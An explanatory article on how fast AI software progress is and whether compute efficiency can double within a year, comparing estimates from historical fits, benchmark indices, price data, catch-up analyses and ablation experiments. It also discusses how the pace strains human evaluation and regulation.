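# Can AI software capability double within a year, and can people keep up if it does?

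## What it means for software capability to double

AI systems improve partly because developers run them on more and better hardware, and partly because developers find better algorithms, data and training methods for the hardware they already have. Researchers call the second kind of improvement software progress, or algorithmic progress. Several groups have estimated its speed, usually as a doubling time, the number of months that some quantity takes to double. Their estimates range from about two months to more than two years, partly because the groups disagree about the rate of progress and partly because they measure different quantities. A few commonly used measures cannot double in any useful sense.

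### Training a model

The systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training means adjusting the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is poor. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs, such as a program that passes its tests, and penalises bad ones.

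Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models whose training took from about 10^23 to more than 10^26 operations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware progress, which increases operations per dollar, from software progress, which increases performance per operation. If every chip factory stopped improving its products, operations per dollar would stall, but researchers could still increase performance per operation by developing better training methods.

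### Efficiency and task length

Compute efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute required for language models had halved about every eight months, compared with the two-year doubling time for hardware under Moore's Law.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. A developer who uses four times as much training compute, with methods three times as efficient, raises effective compute twelvefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also treats efficiency as a multiplier on training compute. Training compute and efficiency both have a true zero, so "twice as much" has its ordinary meaning.

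The multiplier can vary with the size of the model. A method that halves the compute needed for a small model may reduce it by much more or much less for a very large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured gains depend strongly on the scale of compute and on the older method used as the reference point. An efficiency figure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which methods the researchers compared and at what scale.

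The time horizon, a measure closer to everyday work, is the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

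METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that point at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The figure describes how difficult the task is, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The model typically finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate also combines tasks on which the model's odds are very different. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

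Hours have a true zero too, so a doubling of the time horizon is well defined. It is also less sensitive than the horizon itself to errors in the human times. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be off if the stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which can't be tested without more data from METR.

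### An index and a loss

Most tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score per model. Ho and colleagues set out the statistical model behind the index, in which each AI model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. An AI model's expected result on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. An AI model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

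The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Stretching the whole scale also leaves them unchanged if the slopes shrink to match. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

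Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on this scale in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. The percentage gain is not meaningful, because it depends on where Epoch chose to place GPT-5. With GPT-5 at 150, the gain is 11%. If Epoch had placed GPT-5 at 50 and kept the same spacing, GPT-6 Astra would score 66 and the gain would be 32%, even though every model's answers would be the same. The difference in points is informative. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth on the index and exponential growth in task length can describe the same history.

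Pretraining loss comes from the first stage of training and measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a long text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure as a common yardstick for AI developers.

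Zero loss would mean perfect prediction, which no model can reach on ordinary text because people do not write predictably enough. Halving the loss would not double anything a user could identify. Loss also depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the recent fall in loss at 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 earlier. These figures show that loss is falling faster than before, but they do not give a doubling time.

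The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but index scores of 127 and 149, so loss alone would have missed most of the change between them.

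### From doubling time to yearly growth

If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of

annual factor = 2^(12/T)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| 12 months | 2x | 8x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 23x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 35x |
| 3.6 months | about 10x | about 1,000x |

The eight-month row matches Epoch AI's estimate for compute efficiency, and the seven-month row matches METR's original estimate for time horizons. The last row is METR's newer figure, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor, so a sixfold yearly gain corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 months.

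Small differences in doubling time, shown in the left-hand column, greatly affect annual growth. Halving the doubling time squares the annual growth factor, so shortening it from 7 months to 3.5 raises yearly growth from 3.3x to almost 11x.

### What people mean by "doubling"

If compute efficiency doubles within a year, it is growing, but its growth rate need not be rising. It could double every year for thirty years at the same growth rate.

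A doubling in *the rate of progress* is a change in slope, which is different from a doubling in capability. *METR Time Horizons* uses the phrase correctly when it describes a fall in doubling time from 7 months to about 3.5 as "twice as fast in log space". Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their index, where the yearly gain at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units in 2024. That index can show the yearly gain doubling, but not capability itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also refers to rate when it mentions a METR study in which AI may be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". If efficiency had been doubling every twelve months, a twofold speed-up would reduce the doubling time to six.

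Changes in the growth rate are harder to establish than growth itself. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it needed two to three months to detect a doubling of the growth rate. When there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found no sign of one on the fourth.

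"Twice as capable" has no agreed meaning for a model, and doubling efficiency does not give it one. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to the score. Their central estimate is that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about nine doublings, with a range of eight to thirteen.

A doubled time horizon does not define doubled capability either. METR (2026) warns in a note on the measure's limits that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and each take a person longer to resolve. The horizon also varies by type of work. For tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, it was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

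### Catching up and moving the frontier

The word "efficiency" covers two situations that can give very different numbers. One is catch-up progress, which means matching an existing capability with less compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train the best model in the world, and a year later a rival matches that model with 25 units. The compute needed for that capability has fallen fourfold in a year, which means efficiency has doubled every six months.

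But the rival had the advantage of knowing that the target was reachable, and it may also have trained its model on the leading model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Suppose that the leading company, with no one to copy, meanwhile spends another 100 units on its own improved methods and gets a model that would have taken 150 units with the previous year's methods. Efficiency at the frontier has then risen by a factor of 1.5, which gives a doubling time of a little over 20 months. Both figures describe software progress in the same year, but the six-month figure is relevant to how soon a capability spreads to developers with less money, and the 20-month figure to how soon new capabilities appear.

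Catch-up figures can also be badly wrong over short intervals. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had made different choices at about the same time, but treating the difference as a month of progress would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold (5^12) in a year.

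### The pace of people

Human reading speed, working hours and legislative calendars do not double along with software capability. Even specialists find the trend hard to track. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had measured one model at around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

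By the same formula as before, if checking or responding takes D months, the measured quantity grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the meantime. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Even at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the quantity grows by only about 9% in two weeks. If a law takes two years to pass and take effect, the quantity it addresses doubles in that time at a doubling time of 24 months, grows eightfold at 8 months, and grows about a hundredfold at 3.6 months.

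Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. A shorter doubling time makes waiting riskier without making the evidence arrive any faster. If the doubling time halved, a regulator would have to halve its delay to keep capability from growing more than before in the meantime.

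## Estimates from historical records of trained models

Most estimates of how fast compute efficiency doubles come from data on existing models. For each model, a researcher needs the release date, the training compute and a score for its performance. The simplest method is to pick a score, find successive models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. A more elaborate method fits a single formula, relating score, compute and date, to all the models at once. Both methods are inexpensive because they don't require training any models. But the researcher can't control how the models were built, and companies changed their algorithms, data and budgets at the same time.

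### Progress in ordinary algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of progress in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, though the rates varied widely. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, a standard kind of logic problem, improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, roughly doubled in speed every year.

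Grace warned that the second figure came from a field that drew attention for its speed-ups. She also expected well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about, because easily measured things may improve faster than the rest.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduced the selection problem by drawing its sample from 57 textbooks, whose writers had chosen the algorithms they thought important enough to discuss. The sample contained 113 families, each a set of algorithms for the same problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson worked out how many steps each algorithm needs. The share of families that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the input, from 18% for a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. About half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically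 because someone found an algorithm whose number of steps no longer grew exponentially with the size of the input.

The median family improved by 28% a year on the largest of these problems, a doubling time of almost three years. A field that doubles its efficiency within a year is therefore unusual, though some have done so.

### A scaling law with a time term

Nobody can calculate in advance how many steps a neural network needs to learn something, so researchers measure how much compute models actually used to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months, and that better algorithms explained between 25 and 70% of the total gains.

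The 2024 paper applied the same approach to language models. It used this formula:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's loss per token on a test text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. N is the number of weights in the model, and A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few of them. The exponent α sets how quickly this extra loss shrinks as the model grows. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and B / D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Without the exponential factors, the equation is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which has no variable for the date.

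The exponential factors make the loss depend on the model's publication date, Y, relative to a reference year, Y₀. The parameters g and h are the rates at which the two kinds of extra loss shrink each year when N and D stay the same. If both rates were zero, a model from 2023 would do no better than a model from 2013 with the same size and data.

If the rates are positive, the newer model does better, as if it had more weights and more data than it really has. One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(g/α) and D by e^(h/β). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows each year by the product of those two factors, which gives

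doubling time in years = ln 2 / (g/α + h/β)

The fitted values were α = 0.068, g = 0.004, β = 0.040 and h = 0.036. The ratios g/α and h/β are therefore about 0.06 and 0.90, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years. That is 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4. Almost all of the gain in this calculation comes from the data term, h/β, but the split is unreliable. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, g tended to be high when h was low. The combined rate was statistically significantly different from zero, but neither g nor h was on its own.

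The team fit the formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The version they chose sets E to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

The 95% interval around the estimate runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The NeurIPS version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a doubling time of eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That wider interval corresponds to efficiency gains of about 1.5x to 64x a year. Both intervals include doubling times longer than a year, so the study that people usually cite for "eight months" does not by itself establish that efficiency doubled within a year.

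As a check, the team also drew lines through models that matched three older ones. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. The estimated halving time therefore varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

Extrapolating the fit from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more. No pair of models in the data shows a gain near 22,000x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for that number by retraining old and new designs. The estimate applies only to the years through 2023 and excludes post-training.

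### What the time term absorbs

In this formula, anything that improved year by year counts as algorithmic progress. That includes cleaner training data, because the formula does not separate better text from better use of the same text. It also includes longer contexts, meaning that models can take more text into account at once. According to a rough calculation in the paper, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts could have been 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

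The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how the estimate can be wrong if they don't. Suppose a company with better methods can lead the market on a modest amount of data, while its rivals need far more. Among models from the same year, the ones with the most data would then tend to have the weakest methods. More data would seem to help less than it does, so the fitted β would be too low. The estimate of progress divides by β, so it would be too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the estimate would instead be too low.

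The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the correlation between data and quality was 0.5 or −0.5. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the historical fit. Taken at face value, this difference means the historical fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and correcting for that would lengthen an eight-month doubling time to six years.

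Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 paper, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). But the full correction is probably too big. Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, and most of the models in the data fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. The lines through Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher do not use β, and the slowest of them gives 15 months. However, the published intervals do not include this source of error.

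### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) instead uses the combined capability score that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues fitted the score to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using both Epoch AI's own tests and outside sources. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the scale depends on overlap between the benchmarks that different models have taken. For example, if one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the same medium test and a hard one, the medium test makes the two models comparable. The index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

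A model's overall score does not fully capture its specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But the predictions were good for most benchmarks with enough data.

To get from the score to a rate of progress, the team used a second formula:

C = k · log F + b

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability rises as compute grows, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The slope is hard to separate from b because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The team therefore compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. They had usable data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each.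 The average slope was 0.168.

Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model by subtraction. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the central estimate is a sixfold gain a year.

The value of k comes from twelve models from one company, and the estimate is very sensitive to k. The table shows how much the estimate changes with other choices.

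| Method in the 2025 paper | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the three families | 6x | 4.6 months |
| Slope from Llama only | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Slope from Llama 2 only | 4x | 6 months |
| Slope from Llama 3.1 only | 20x | 2.8 months |
| Average slope, following the models with the highest b | 9x | 3.8 months |
| Slope from all models with known or estimated compute | 2.7x | 8.4 months |
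| Ordinary regression on compute and release date | 20x | 2.8 months |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores (median) | 10x | 3.6 months |

Including the uncertainty in each model family, the main method gives a range of 1x to 50x, where 1x means no progress. The high figures come from Llama 3.1, whose scores rose less with compute, so the estimate attributes more of the historical improvement to better methods. The team could not explain the difference and had no strong reason to exclude the family.

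The 2.7x figure is probably too low. Fitting a line to models from all years counts some improvements from better methods as effects of compute, which makes k too large. For the same reason, the regression in the next row separates the effects of compute and methods poorly. The direct comparisons don't use k, but they use only six to twelve models in each score band, and their results range from 2x to 400x a year.

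All of these figures depend on benchmarks, and developers can train for them. Ho and colleagues tested for this by splitting recent benchmarks into those that at least one major developer had publicly reported and those that none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported set, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The test was not powerful, because it used only 19 benchmarks, but it gives no sign that training for benchmarks explains most of the sixfold gain.

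### Prices

Another way to estimate progress is from the prices customers pay. In *Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, and some from competition that reduced profit margins. To account for both, they looked only at open models, which competing companies can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of around 3x a year.

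*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result next to Epoch AI's eight-month estimate and a figure of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. As halving times, the three are 7½, 8 and 6 months. They agree less than they appear to, because the price study concerns the cost of running a model, while the eight-month estimate concerns the compute for pretraining it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may save no training compute. Amodei's figure is also an informed guess.

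### The estimate of 16x to 60x for catching up

The highest estimate comes from the simplest method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it fits a line to the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines shows the compute requirement falling 16-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months. A weighted average shows it falling about 60-fold a year, halving about every two months.

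In one of the author's checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall roughly 40x a year.

But the individual lines vary enormously. The line for 45 points implies a gain of 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months of each other. Epoch AI treats that figure as an obvious outlier.

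A critic objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe both companies used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next model to reach that score looks like a breakthrough even if its methods are ordinary. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with such models and with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

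The author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought this was a large fall for removing one or two data points, and trusted the median more. That seems right, because the 60x figure depends on a few extreme lines, while removing the two models did not change the 16x figure.

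Errors in the compute estimates affect both figures. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from other public information. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year, until the author found that a couple of the estimates were wrong. The method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it picks the lowest compute at each score, so an estimate that is too low gets used, while one that is too high usually drops out. Missing estimates also affect the results. The data had no usable compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute.

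The critic had other reasons to think the gains were overstated. Developers are more likely to have trained later models for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which improves their scores but uses compute that the training figure leaves out. This longer reasoning is real software progress, though some of the compute saved in training is offset by the extra compute needed to run the model.

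The analysis also counts distilled models, which the author defends by pointing out that developers who are catching up do learn from existing models. That is reasonable for measuring catch-up progress, but it makes the 16x figure a poor estimate of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. Including them changed the estimate only from 6x to 5x, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so the "undistilled" group may still include many distilled models.

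MIRI's author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, and did not adopt 60x as an overall view. The critic used the author's data to forecast about 13x for one particular level of performance, and agreed that 3x was too low for catching up.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Ho's February 2026 article gathers these estimates and adds Ho's own. Ho's best guess is that software progress, counting all training compute including post-training, runs at about 10x a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below that range, the estimate implies about a 90% chance that efficiency at least doubles in a year. The later work in Epoch AI's list of publications on software progress includes no new estimates of the rate.

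The move from 3x to 10x is a judgement, not the result of a new fit. It was made partly because the 2024 estimate left out post-training, which has since become a large part of how developers improve their models. Early reasoning models alone brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody outside the companies can estimate a trend from such cases, because so little is public about how much compute post-training takes. A simpler comparison gives a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

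Epoch AI's article also argues that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for what these studies measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, efficiency should have improved about a million-fold over that time, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

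Consistent with this suspicion, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that, with data and model size held fixed, algorithmic progress was only around 1.6x a year, a doubling time of nearly 18 months.

Ho's other explanation is that a few inventions save more compute in larger models. If so, companies gained efficiency just by building bigger models with methods they already had, and the gains would slow if compute stopped growing. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from historical records, because nobody ever trained a model with GPT-2's design and data using DeepSeek-V3's compute.

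## Controlled experiments that retrain old and new methods

Researchers can run small versions of that missing experiment. They train one model with a given innovation and another without it, at several levels of compute, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Researchers call this kind of removal or swap an ablation. Because the experimenter decides which methods go with which amounts of data, these experiments avoid the bias that Whitfill found in the historical fits. They use small models, though, because retraining the largest ones would cost far too much.

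### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later image classifiers with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. They trained the later designs from scratch and recorded when each one matched AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass.

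The result depends on training details. AlexNet's creators trained it for 90 passes, but it had reached nearly all of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x and the halving time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far the weights move at each step. This often raised the measured efficiency of a newer design by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

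The choice of accuracy target also affects how much progress is measured. Erdil and Besiroglu, who used a statistical fit to get their nine-month estimate for image recognition, point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and that using a low target tends to understate progress.

### Taking a language model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold historical gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, November 2025).

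The team started with a small transformer with 3.6 million weights. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models and lets the model relate each token directly to the earlier ones. The team replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the size of the training steps each time, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

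| Newer component | Its job | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.87x (1.67x in a later revision) |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
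| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the training steps over time | under 1.05x |

These savings don't multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer with four of the components reverted at once. Multiplying the separate savings would make the modern transformer 3.43 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An old component probably does worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

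The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer needed 6.28 times less compute to reach the same loss. Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took figures from other studies: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3x for better datasets and about 1.6x for better tokenizers. Multiplying these four figures gives about 60x. The historical estimate is more than 350 times larger.

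### Savings that grow with scale

The team found the missing gains when it trained models of several sizes. The LSTM needed about six times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 operations.

This happens when two designs improve with compute at different rates. Above some floor, a model's loss falls roughly as a power of its training compute C. If the excess loss falls as C^(−p) for the old design and as C^(−q) for the new one, then

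saving = k · C^(1 − p/q)

where k is a constant and C is the compute used by the old design. If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. The team found roughly this for the modern and retro transformers, and for the two optimisers. If q is larger than p, as it was for transformers compared with LSTMs, the saving keeps growing for as long as both trends hold. The team extrapolated it to 91x at the scale of 2017 and 725x at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for the 2023 frontier.

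The other innovation that depends on scale is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally, so that a hundred times more compute allows a model ten times larger and ten times more data. Under Kaplan's rule the data grows too slowly, so the part of the loss that comes from too little data also shrinks slowly, and a larger model can't make up for it. The team calculated this effect from Hoffmann's scaling law without training any models. The two rules are about equally efficient near 10^20 operations, where they recommend similar proportions, but the newer one needs 3.7x less compute at the 2023 scale.

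Together with 2.6x from the smaller innovations, this came to 6,930x in the original version of the paper. The revised version lowers the transformer's contribution from 725x to 352x and the total to 3,360x, with a range from 485x to 35,860x under other assumptions. A gain of 3,360x is 11.7 doublings, 10.3 of which come from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The historical estimate of 22,000x is 14.4 doublings. The experiments therefore account for most of those doublings, and better data and many small innovations could plausibly account for the rest.

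### One history, several doubling times

A gain of 22,000x in ten years is 14.4 doublings, or about one every 8 months. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the same ten years of inventions brought a gain of only about 20x, which is 4.3 doublings, or about one every 28 months.

Between these extremes, the estimated gain at 10^18 operations is 155x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 13 months, compared with about 7 months if compute grows with the frontier. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which implies about 18 months.

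| Compute | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing with the frontier (historical fit) | 22,000x | ten years | 8 months |
| Growing with the frontier (experiments, first version) | 21,400x | 2017–2025 | 7 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 | 155x | 2017–2025 | 13 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 | 155x | 2012–2023 | 18 months |
| Fixed at 10^16 | 20x | ten years | 28 months |

So efficiency doubled in under a year for developers who kept scaling up, but took more than a year to double for those whose compute stayed the same. The doubling time depends on the dates chosen, and the experiments can't determine which dates to use, because most of the gain came from a single invention, the transformer, in 2017. A doubling time averages that jump with the years of slower progress around it. Forethought notes that without the transformer, the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer.

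The rate also depends on which older method is the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. The developer's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

All of the large figures rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, and nobody knows whether the two trends stay straight over that range. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the experiments as conclusive proof that the standard model of algorithmic progress is wrong, which is too strong. But other estimates support the direction of the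 effect. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 60x saving from the switch to transformers, and another study estimated 20x to 50x at around 10^19 operations. Both are well above the sixfold saving at the smallest scale.

### Training speedruns

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants race to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the data. METR (2026) counted 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Training speed rose 31-fold over that period, doubling about every four and a half months.

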